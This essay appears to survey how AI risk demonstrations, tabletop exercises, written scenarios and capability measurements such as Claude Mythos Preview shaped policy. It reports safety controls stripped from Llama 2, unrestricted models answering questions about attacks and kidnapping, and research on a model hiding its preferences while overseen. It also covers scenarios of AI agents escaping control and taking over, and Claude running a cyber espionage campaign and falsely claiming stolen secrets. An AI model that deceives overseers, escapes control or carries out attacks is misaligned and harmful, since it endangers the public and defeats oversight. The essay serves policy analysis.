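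By July Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted a new agency, licences for companies developing high-risk AI, outside audits, limits on some uses of AI in elections, and labels on AI-made content. The labels and election limits have some connection to cloned voices. The licences more closely match Sam Altman's testimony at the May hearing, which suggested licensing and testing for the most capable models. In September Blumenthal hoped to present legislation by the end of the year, according to his office. Congress has not created the agency or the licences.

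### A box of test tubes

Also in 2023, the biochemist Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube onto the White House grounds. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that might have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). A New York Times article by Dance, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, appears to describe the same box. In that account, the geneticist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help, put the unassembled pieces into tubes, and packed them for a colleague to take to a White House meeting.

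The box is probably the most memorable object used in a warning about AI. It showed that a chatbot could give accurate advice to a geneticist, and that a geneticist could obtain the pieces. Esvelt knew what to ask and would have noticed a wrong answer, so the demonstration left open whether a beginner could have done the same. No one assembled the pieces, so the officials had to take the hardest part of the claim on trust.

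The tubes were evidence about suppliers as much as about chatbots, since someone might have bought the same contents using a textbook instead of a chatbot. The synthesis screening provision in Executive Order 14110 is consistent with a concern about suppliers, but it also had older sources, and nobody can separate their influence from that of the demonstration.

Any effect the demonstration had was also easy to lose. A new official can read a predecessor's memo, but that will not have the same effect as sitting across a table from the test tubes. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that after Trump's return, the White House removed all the staff of its pandemic preparedness office and closed the National Security Council's health security unit. The pandemic office came back in the spring of 2026, when Ebola was spreading in Africa.

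### The open model and the internet

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, described a demonstration to senators rather than showing it to them. On September 13, 2023, more than two-thirds of the Senate attended a closed forum with technology executives and their critics. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald, Harris told the room that his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safety controls from Llama 2, an AI model that Meta lets anyone download and modify, and that the model had then given instructions for a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. The account of this exchange comes from two anonymous attendees, though the Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) confirms that Harris criticised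 the model in front of Zuckerberg.

Harris had claimed that the controls were easy to remove and that the resulting answer was dangerous. Zuckerberg addressed only the second claim. The first was more awkward for him, because his prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), had defended open models partly by listing the safeguards that Meta built into them and the filters that cloud companies could add. If a small team could remove the safeguards in an afternoon and run the model without a cloud company, that part of his defense was weak even if the recipe was useless.

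Zuckerberg was probably right about the recipe. Seven weeks earlier, Amodei had described even the leading models as unreliable on such questions, and Llama 2 was not among the strongest. The senators could not check because they had not seen the answer or an expert's assessment of it, and individual members could not ask questions during the morning session. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to reporters, "The people of Massachusetts did not send me here not to ask questions."

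No restriction on open models followed. Some senators had been worried before Harris spoke. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, shows that the two senators wrote to Zuckerberg in June about the leak of an earlier model, which was by then available to anyone in the world. Fortune (2023) reported that December that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, still thought comprehensive bipartisan legislation would be "exceedingly ambitious" after nine forums and 165 guests.

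### Exhibitions and private showings

Advocates have since tried to let officials use the technology themselves. On February 24, 2025, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a group that lobbied for AI safety laws, brought researchers from 14 universities to a House office building. The group's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) reports that Representative Bill Foster and many congressional staffers tried tools that designed new viruses, faked voices and misreported where drones were. Foster had supported the event, so he needed little persuading. The group was confident that the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass legislation, but it named no bill.

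Two of the exhibits came from a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One was a system that telephoned businesses and conversed in a synthetic voice. MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025* describes the students' plan to play recorded calls to businesses that had volunteered and, where possible, to place a live one. The students warned that such a system could swamp congressional offices with fake calls from constituents, a well-chosen example for an audience that answers those calls.

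The other exhibit, on deception, drew on published research in which an AI model concealed its preferences when it detected that people were overseeing it. A sceptical staffer might reasonably suspect that a deceptive chatbot on a laptop was following a script, but could check the published research. The students paired each exhibit with proposals, including watermarks for synthetic voices and compulsory outside audits of the most capable models.

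CivAI, a non-profit founded in 2023 by two software engineers, wants officials to understand what AI can currently do, but does not recommend policies. It says it has given more than 100 briefings. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes one for legislative staff in California in May 2025. Josh Lowenthal, a member of the State Assembly, let CivAI clone his voice and image. He found the results "strikingly accurate" and called the presentation a wake-up call. It also included fake news stories about polling stations closing because of threats.

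Michael Moore, head of information security for Arizona's secretary of state, gave the same demonstration to election officials in the state's 15 counties. "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you," he said. He may well be right. The experiments on vividness mostly compared texts, whereas someone who hears her own voice saying things she never said has experienced a mild form of the harm.

A law that resulted from the demonstrations is harder to find. Montana had just become the 25th state with a law on election deepfakes, and President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which covers AI-made intimate images, in the same week as the article. Legislators were plainly willing to act on deepfakes, but fakes of voters' neighbours and of celebrities were already in the news, and one small non-profit can hardly be credited with laws in 25 states. CivAI has since added a demonstration about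 biological attacks. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* (January 2026) covers its private showings to officials there. Alarm counts as attention on the scale of responses, and there is no policy to connect with it.

### Members of Congress at the keyboard

On April 22, 2026, researchers and students from NCITE took AI models without safety restrictions to Capitol Hill and invited members of Congress to try them. NCITE (2026) reports that the prompts were about attacks, explosives and other violence, and that the models answered in detail. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress. He said it replied in under three seconds with ways to find members and the best places to kidnap them.

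The committee invited the researchers back to demonstrate for the rest of Congress, and on September 1 they set up seven laptop stations in its hearing room. One staffer got a plan for a terrorist attack from a chatbot and then typed, "Should I do this?" The chatbot replied, "Yes, you should." The staffers shook their heads, and one called it scary.

That reply is the weakest evidence of the day, though it is the part people will repeat. A model that almost never refuses will tend to agree with its user, and someone who asks for an attack plan is unlikely to need encouragement. Andrew Ogles, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, made a more useful point in April when he noted how easy most of the tools were to get. NCITE counts more than 5,000 models of the least restricted kind, up from none in 2023. People can run them on their own computers, where no company sees the questions. A law that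 made the big AI companies' chatbots refuse more requests would not affect these models.

Representative Don Bacon, who had not known that such models existed, discussed with the researchers how to defend against them. NCITE's director, Gina Ligon, said the people in the room were going to make the laws, but neither of the centre's accounts mentions a bill or rule resulting from the two events. If the committee does produce one, the demonstrations will not have been the only influence. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee in the same week as the April demonstration, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Those briefings covered recent models and their implications for cybersecurity, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made a pressing subject. Garbarino was already holding private roundtables with AI executives.

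The clearest documented response to a test of this kind is Sherrod Brown's letter to the banks, although the journalists who ran that test did not do it for officials. The test involved a real bank's voice check, so Brown knew immediately whom to write to and what to ask.

### Is the answer right, and is it new?

A listener can judge a cloned voice directly because the voice is itself the tool of the fraud. But few members of Congress could tell a workable laboratory protocol from confident nonsense, and a chatbot can write either. CivAI describes its demonstrations as "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand", which is fair for the deepfakes but wrong for biology. In Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the AI companies make the general objection that their tools do not provide enough information to cause real-world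 harm. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had made a similar point about medicine to the Senate forum, saying that GPT-4's good score on the medical school entrance exam did not make it fit to advise patients.

One reply is to have experts check the answers, as Esvelt did for the box. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, reports a more systematic check of three leading models from 2024 and concludes that their guidance on producing a known virus in the laboratory was accurate. The paper also disputes the idea that such work depends on skill that nobody can put into words, citing a Norwegian extremist who successfully carried out complex chemistry.

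This refutes the claim that the answers are gibberish. A beginner still might not be able to use them, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason to doubt that they could. It would also be better if the people who wrote the questions did not mark the answers.

Uplift studies make the comparison needed to test Zuckerberg's objection that the information is on the internet anyway. RAND's red-team study of January 2024 supported the objection, but the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues undercut it. The objection was therefore strong when Zuckerberg made it and is now much weaker, at least for work that needs no laboratory. It was never quite complete, because facts scattered over many sources are less useful to an attacker than the same facts selected, ordered and explained on request.

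A demonstration could include a rough version of this comparison. Neither of NCITE's accounts mentions one, though it would have required only an eighth laptop with a search engine open and someone qualified to judge which answer was better.

### Who needs to read it

A demonstration can show that a system answers a dangerous question without showing the answer. Garbarino's account of his kidnapping question includes the speed of the reply and its general contents, but no places. Ogles cared about access, and the staffer from September cared about whether the model would answer. None of these reactions depended on the operational detail, and nothing in the other cases suggests that an official needed it to make a decision.

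The people who need the detail are those who have to judge or repair the system. Esvelt, who has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic, says of the companies, "anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix." But he withheld some of his chatbot conversations from the New York Times because he thought they were too dangerous to share.

Officials may suspect a trick if they cannot read the whole reply, which is a good argument for showing it to them, but letting them type their own question removes most of that suspicion. The demonstrator could put the official's question to an ordinary chatbot, which refuses, and then to an unrestricted model, and cover the screen after the first lines. A government specialist with the right clearance could read the rest beforehand or afterwards and report how accurate it was and how it compared with search results. Covering the reply matters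 outside biology too. Garbarino was unusually well placed to judge the answer to his question because he knows where members of Congress go, but a correct answer would have shown everyone in the room, including visitors, a plan for attacking his colleagues.

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi argues for clear triggers for government action on AI and biology, in addition to companies' voluntary safeguards. A demonstration could serve as a trigger if officials decided beforehand what result would count. They might agree, for example, that an agency must act once independent specialists rate an unrestricted model's answers as clearly more useful to a novice than an hour with a search engine. The officials would need to see the ratings and know who gave them.

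## Tabletop exercises and written scenarios

Officials who have agreed on a trigger may still not know what to do once it is set off. A tabletop exercise is an inexpensive way to find out. It is a guided discussion in which participants play decision-makers as an imagined crisis unfolds. Armed forces and health departments have used such exercises for decades, and researchers began running them on AI around 2020. A written or filmed scenario tells a similar story without asking anyone to make decisions, so it reaches far more people.

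### Inside an exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise that needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the most senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser who has called them together. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything the designers have not changed is the same as today.

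In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The players question the expert, argue about what to do and recommend a response to the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. The players make new recommendations, then review their first ones in the debrief. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

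Nearly all the detail concerns consequences. In their summary of the scenario, Smith and colleagues do not explain how the agents escaped control or which weaknesses they exploited, and the players could debate a response without knowing. All four groups that played this scenario asked who was responsible, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. The players wanted to confront China, perhaps around Taiwan, if it had attacked, but wanted its help within days if an AI system had escaped. They also asked whether they could shut down the riskiest systems without shutting down everything.

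A general warning was enough for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of power and water systems. The same was true of the broad measure in the cost-loss example.

Too much realism in a scenario can fuel conspiracy theories later. In March 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) held an exercise about a fictional attack with a strain of monkeypox, beginning in May 2022. A real outbreak spread to many countries that same month, and conspiracy theorists took the exercise as evidence of a plot. The participants would probably have learned just as much from a scenario with an invented virus.

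### Dark Winter

The most famous exercise of this kind, Dark Winter, took place on June 22 and 23, 2001, at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* lists former senator Sam Nunn as the president, a former head of the CIA as the head of the CIA, and Oklahoma governor Frank Keating as himself. Journalists questioned Nunn at a mock press conference. In the script, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), the players receive their information through briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips.

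The exercise had three turns, each a meeting of the National Security Council. The first was supposed to deal with other crises, including the deployment of an aircraft carrier to the Middle East, but the health secretary reported smallpox in Oklahoma City, and cases soon appeared in Georgia and Pennsylvania. According to The Vindicator's *Dark Winter*, there were 24 confirmed cases on the first day, and the president ordered faster vaccine production. By the second meeting, set about a week later, some 2,000 people were ill. By the end, smallpox had reached 16,000 people in 25 states and 15 other countries, and the players had "watched helplessly", according to Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002).

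The players in Dark Winter never learned how the attackers had spread the virus. They argued about the vaccine shortage (the United States had 7 to 12 million doses), whether the states or the federal government was in charge, and how far they could restrict people's movements. The designers concluded that hospitals and vaccine makers had no spare capacity for such an attack and that the levels of government were badly coordinated. Lakoff points out in *Unprepared* that the exercise had no team playing the enemy, unlike RAND's political exercises of the 1960s. The players therefore spent their time on the country's own weaknesses instead of an opponent's intentions, and a government can fix its own weaknesses without a tactical warning.

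Nunn told a House hearing a month later that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". Judging by the dates, Dark Winter played a smaller part in the American decision to stockpile smallpox vaccine for the whole population than people often claim. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had ordered 40 million doses in September 2000, nine months before the exercise, so health officials already knew that the supply was too small. The large order, for another 155 million doses, came in late November 2001, after the September 11 attacks and after letters containing anthrax had killed five people.

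Smallpox vaccine does not protect against anthrax, so the anthrax letters alone do not explain why the government bought it. Somebody had to persuade officials that smallpox might be next. The Dark Winter exercise probably helped, since one of its designers, Randall Larsen, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on September 20. But specialists had been warning about smallpox since the 1990s and might have persuaded officials without it. Most likely, the attacks created the urgency and led to the funding, and the exercise made it easier for officials to choose smallpox vaccine as one response.

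### Races and crises

Most exercises about AI cover either how a race to build it might unfold or how a government should handle an emergency. In Intelligence Rising, which is of the first type, players control the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 of these games in a 2025 article in the journal *Futures*. They found that races made the imagined world less stable, and that players often reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them. The review relied on the recollections of facilitators, some of whom had also designed the game.

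The AI Futures Project, which produced the written scenario *AI 2027*, has run a four-hour exercise more than 30 times for groups of 8 to 14. It says past players include AI company researchers, journalists and congressional staffers. When play begins, an American company has just built an AI system that programs better than any human, and China has stolen it. Most games end with superintelligence, all include cyberattacks, and a few escalate to a world war.

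The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, chose a much narrower problem. On June 13, 2024, it gathered more than 50 AI experts to respond to an imagined security incident involving an AI system, according to Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. They practised sharing information between companies and government. CISA held a second exercise that September and published a voluntary guide to such cooperation in January 2025. The guide is the clearest product of any AI exercise so far, but the first exercise was meant to help write it, according to SoS-VO's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, so the exercise probably improved a measure that CISA had planned anyway.

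RAND has run more AI exercises than any other organization covered here. Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion, one-year project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An American company then claims to have built it already and asks Washington for help. After six runs, a credible way to check such claims emerged as one of the main needs.

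Another RAND scenario begins with the accidental release of a virus that an AI model had designed. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. The capability players most wanted was better outbreak surveillance, which would also detect a natural virus. One of the main issues remained whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. A frightening AI scenario can therefore leave officials wanting something other than a law on AI.

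### Members of Congress and European officials

On July 21, 2026, members of the House committees on homeland security and on China played the role of the U.S. government in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) names three Republicans and two Democrats among the players. The scenario is set in the summer of 2027. China has surrounded the island with a military exercise that might be the start of an invasion, and hackers are targeting the ports and railways that American forces would need. Members had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving troops would deter China or make matters worse.

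The think tank CSIS designed the game and describes it in *Red Kraken*. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five were connected with AI, such as logistics software. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. CSIS trained an AI agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations, and the agent chose China's moves. The members spread their defences widely, so the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. When the members protected the main transport hubs, the agent also began attacking the software and data that companies use to schedule cargo.

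Members could act on this description of the mechanism. They could see how an enemy might delay an army while destroying little, without having to learn how to break into a port's network.

Decisions that followed from the game are harder to find. Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members' side, said afterwards that Taiwan was "ill-prepared" and suggested exploring cyber weapons as part of military aid, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). CSIS asked Congress to renew a law on sharing information about cyber threats and to pass two bills on state and local cybersecurity, at least one of which was older than the game. It also asked for money for more exercises with AI agents, which is work it does itself. Neither account mentions a bill that came out of the game, and AI companies had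 already briefed the members extensively, so even a change of opinion would be hard to attribute to the exercise.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals use an AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that made the model, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download, so pressure on the first company no longer solves the problem.

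These sessions produced better evidence than most about how much detail officials want. The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They could not independently test the model and had to rely on its developer's account of the risk. They found it more useful to give specific, practical information to the organisations most exposed to attack than to issue a broad warning or keep quiet.

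Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on that exercise to recommend that governments immediately assess the most challenging scenarios, but it presents its findings as preliminary.

### AI 2027 and WarGames

A government minister who doesn't have four hours for a tabletop exercise can still read a written scenario on a flight. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known such scenario about AI. It follows a fictional American company that automates its own research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. Readers can choose between two endings. In one, AI kills almost everyone, and in the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its systems.

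The AI Futures Project worked on the story's vividness as well as its forecasts. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the draft, and the team says "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours."

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Few written warnings about AI have reached anyone so senior. But when Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it had to, Vance said he did not know, because China might continue. The scenario depicts both a dangerous race and a dangerous technology, so a reader who worries mainly about losing the race can find support in it for going faster. Two months later the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Vance's remark counts only as attention on the scale of responses, because there is no sign that the scenario made the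 administration more cautious.

The film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, had more effect in the 1980s. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David in June 1983 and a few days later asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey investigated and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of the government's computers.

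This connection is much clearer than the one between *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's executive order, because Reagan asked his question about the film itself. The film contained little new to specialists. Willis Ware, a RAND engineer who advised its writers, had described the weaknesses of shared computers in 1967. The general could answer within about a week because people in the government already understood the danger. If Reagan had asked about something nobody had studied, the film might have led only to a study.

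The directive was binding on federal agencies, but Congress objected to the influence it gave the National Security Agency over civilian computers. In 1987, Congress passed a law that moved responsibility for most of those computers to the agency now called NIST.

### Do exercises change decisions?

Organisers usually report what players recommended, but seldom what they believed beforehand, whether they still held their new opinions months later, or what they did back at work. The AI Futures Project says many participants found its exercise helpful. That is believable, but many might also find a good lecture helpful. Measuring the effect would require randomly assigning officials to an exercise or to a memo with the same facts, then comparing their later decisions, which none of the AI exercises described here did.

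Officials can learn from an exercise and still not change course. In September 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and other senior American officials took part in a war game called Sigma II, which suggested that bombing North Vietnam would not force it to give in. The United States began sustained bombing six months later. In 2019 the US health department led Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a flu pandemic that started in China. It exposed shortages of equipment and confusion over who was in charge, and both problems remained when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

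Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider argue in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022) that war games can reveal how people reason in situations too rare to observe, but that the results depend heavily on the design and on who plays. That dependence is a problem for exercises meant as warnings.

A designer's assumptions can determine how an exercise ends. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002), in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, explain that the designers assumed each smallpox patient would infect ten other people. A 2001 model by CDC researchers assumed three. Without countermeasures, one case leads to 10,000 new cases in the fourth round of infection at the higher rate and 81 at the lower. With the lower rate, Nunn's team might have finished the exercise with vaccine left over. Likewise, many players in Robot Insurgency thought it might be nearly impossible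 to respond to rogue AI agents, but only because the agents had already spread across the world's networks in the scenario, so their opinion is not evidence that real agents could spread that far.

With an AI system in the game, it is even harder to see where a result came from. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no war game run with language models should inform policy until someone makes a case for its safety that others can audit. One danger is that the model decides both what an actor attempts and what happens as a result. CSIS avoided part of this problem by using a simple count of tokens to determine who won each target. CSIS also concluded that the game demonstrated how effectively an agent can mimic Beijing, but a single game cannot show this because nobody knows what Beijing would have done.

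Players also tend to be people who already take the subject seriously. Of the 50 participants in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, only 17 were current or former officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and in one run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND chose the officials partly for their interest in AI or because people who worked on it recommended them. Some of the funding came from donors known for concern about AI risk, although RAND says donors have no influence on its findings. A sceptical committee chair is unlikely to spend two hours on such an exercise, and might reach different conclusions.

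The last objection applies to written scenarios even more than to exercises. People tend to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one, although adding details can only make a story less probable. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though every future that fits the second description also fits the first.

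A scenario with eight steps, each 80% likely if the previous ones have happened, has only about a 17% chance of happening in full, but a reader who finds each step plausible may finish it thinking that it will probably happen. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this difficulty. It starts its exercise in April 2027 of the story because it considers that the last point "anywhere close to a robust prediction", and both of the story's endings come later. The House exercise has a similar weakness, since Defense One reports that American intelligence agencies had judged earlier in the year that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027.

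An unlikely scenario can still be a useful warning if the remedy would also work when events turn out differently. The presenter should therefore give a probability for the harm as well as for the scenario, and say which details could change without affecting the remedy.

Officials can also read several scenarios with conflicting outcomes. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* offers a set for Europe, including one in which AI reaches its technical limits and settles into narrow uses. In that scenario, models still make basic reasoning errors in 2026, which has already proved wrong, but officials who read the whole set are less likely to mistake any one scenario for a forecast.

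The fallacy is less of a problem when officials use the story to test a policy instead of a danger, because the added detail helps show how doubtful a weak plan is. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), also from the AI Futures Project, recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. It argues that many proposals run into difficulties as soon as someone tries. Someone writing such a story about an emergency power to shut down data centres would have to decide who notices the danger, who persuades the minister, how long that takes, and whether the AI system is by then running in another country.

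## A measured capability: how governments responded to Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of several of the largest American banks about it. President Trump signed an executive order eight weeks later. The warning was based on measurements of an existing system, rather than on an exercise or a scenario.

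### An attack that led to a hearing

Officials had heard for years that AI might help hackers. The British government's October 2023 analysis, for example, covered cyberattacks. But even in 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' hacking tasks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on November 13, 2025, describes how a group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but people still made the main decisions. Claude also sometimes invented passwords or claimed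 to have stolen secrets that were already public.

Within two weeks, three Republican chairmen on the House Homeland Security Committee cited the report in letters asking Anthropic and two other companies to testify. At the hearing on December 17, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, asked for government testing of models, better channels for sharing intelligence about attacks, and AI tools for defenders. The committee's transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows Josh Brecheen asking how the government could improve intelligence sharing and Seth Magaziner asking why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to detect the attack. But Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, both Democrats, also used the attack to criticise Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, and Thanedar then asked about visas for skilled workers.

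"If we don't get this right, we're screwed," said Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. The report had identified an attacker, a month and the kinds of target, so it was more specific about an actual threat than anything Anthropic published in April. Even so, a hearing counts only as attention on the scale of responses.

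### What Anthropic published and what it held back

In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that developers had already fixed, the oldest of which was 27 years old.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post published the same day, compared the model with its predecessor. Both made several hundred attempts to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, or working attacks. The older model succeeded twice and Mythos 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning.

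Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before other companies developed equally capable models. Anthropic said it had also been discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

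More than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so Anthropic reported the details only to the software's maintainers. For some flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later sees the document can recompute the code to confirm that the text has not changed. Anthropic promised to publish the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. A hash commits a company to a finding without revealing it, but it does not show that the finding is important, and outsiders could not check the finding in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their secrecy made some claims hard to verify.

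Anthropic was less cautious about flaws that developers had fixed. For some of these, it explained how an attack would work, which could help an attacker against anyone who had not yet installed the fix.

### From a bank meeting to an executive order

Some officials knew about the danger before the public did. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Bessent and Vice President JD Vance had questioned Dario Amodei and other technology executives about AI security a week before the announcement. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* says Mythos was the reason for the call.

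The bank meeting took place at the Treasury on April 7. Bessent and Powell summoned bank chiefs, including the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Anthropic was then fighting the administration in court because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's presence showed that the concern was about the financial system, not that dispute.

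Other financial authorities soon followed. The Bank of Canada met major banks and financial agencies on April 10, and the Bank of England planned a meeting with bank and insurance executives. A week later the Bank of Canada's governor, Tiff Macklem, said financial systems needed to "come to grips" with such models (Lord, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos shows need to 'come to grips' with AI risks*). He added that nobody yet knew the full implications.

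The US government also wanted to use the model. Fortune (2026) reports that the White House budget office told cabinet departments in mid-April that it was preparing safeguards so they could begin using a version of Mythos. The departments included the Pentagon, despite its dispute with the company. Bessent joined a meeting between Amodei and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

Work on an executive order went more slowly. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* describes several disagreements in May. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested that new models might go through a process like drug approval, and other officials quickly contradicted him. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argued that the real problem was Chinese and other models, which would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, and that the country should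 therefore strengthen its own systems. Officials also disagreed over whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should test models. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published details of new testing agreements with companies but had to take the page down within days.

*Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) also describes a dispute between Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, over their roles and how fast Cairncross was moving. On May 21, Trump rejected a draft order hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns.

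Trump signed a version of the executive order on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) calls it scaled back, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls it nearly identical to the shelved version. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It required the cybersecurity agency CISA to issue binding directives on defending civilian agencies' systems, and to make defensive tools easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals and community banks.

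The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they shared it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were capable enough to qualify. The order states that this section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

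Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, sees the order as a fundamental change from the previous hands-off approach. On the scale of responses, the order is binding for federal agencies and voluntary for AI companies. It is too recent to pass the two-year test. The testing framework followed in August, and the government has not published it. AI models had broken into real systems in July, so by August Mythos was no longer the only reason for officials to want such tests.

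### Why the financial officials moved first

Bessent warned the banks on the day of the announcement, but in May he was complaining privately that AI policy was moving too slowly. He presumably knew at least as much about Mythos by then as in April, so a lack of detail about the danger probably does not explain the delay.

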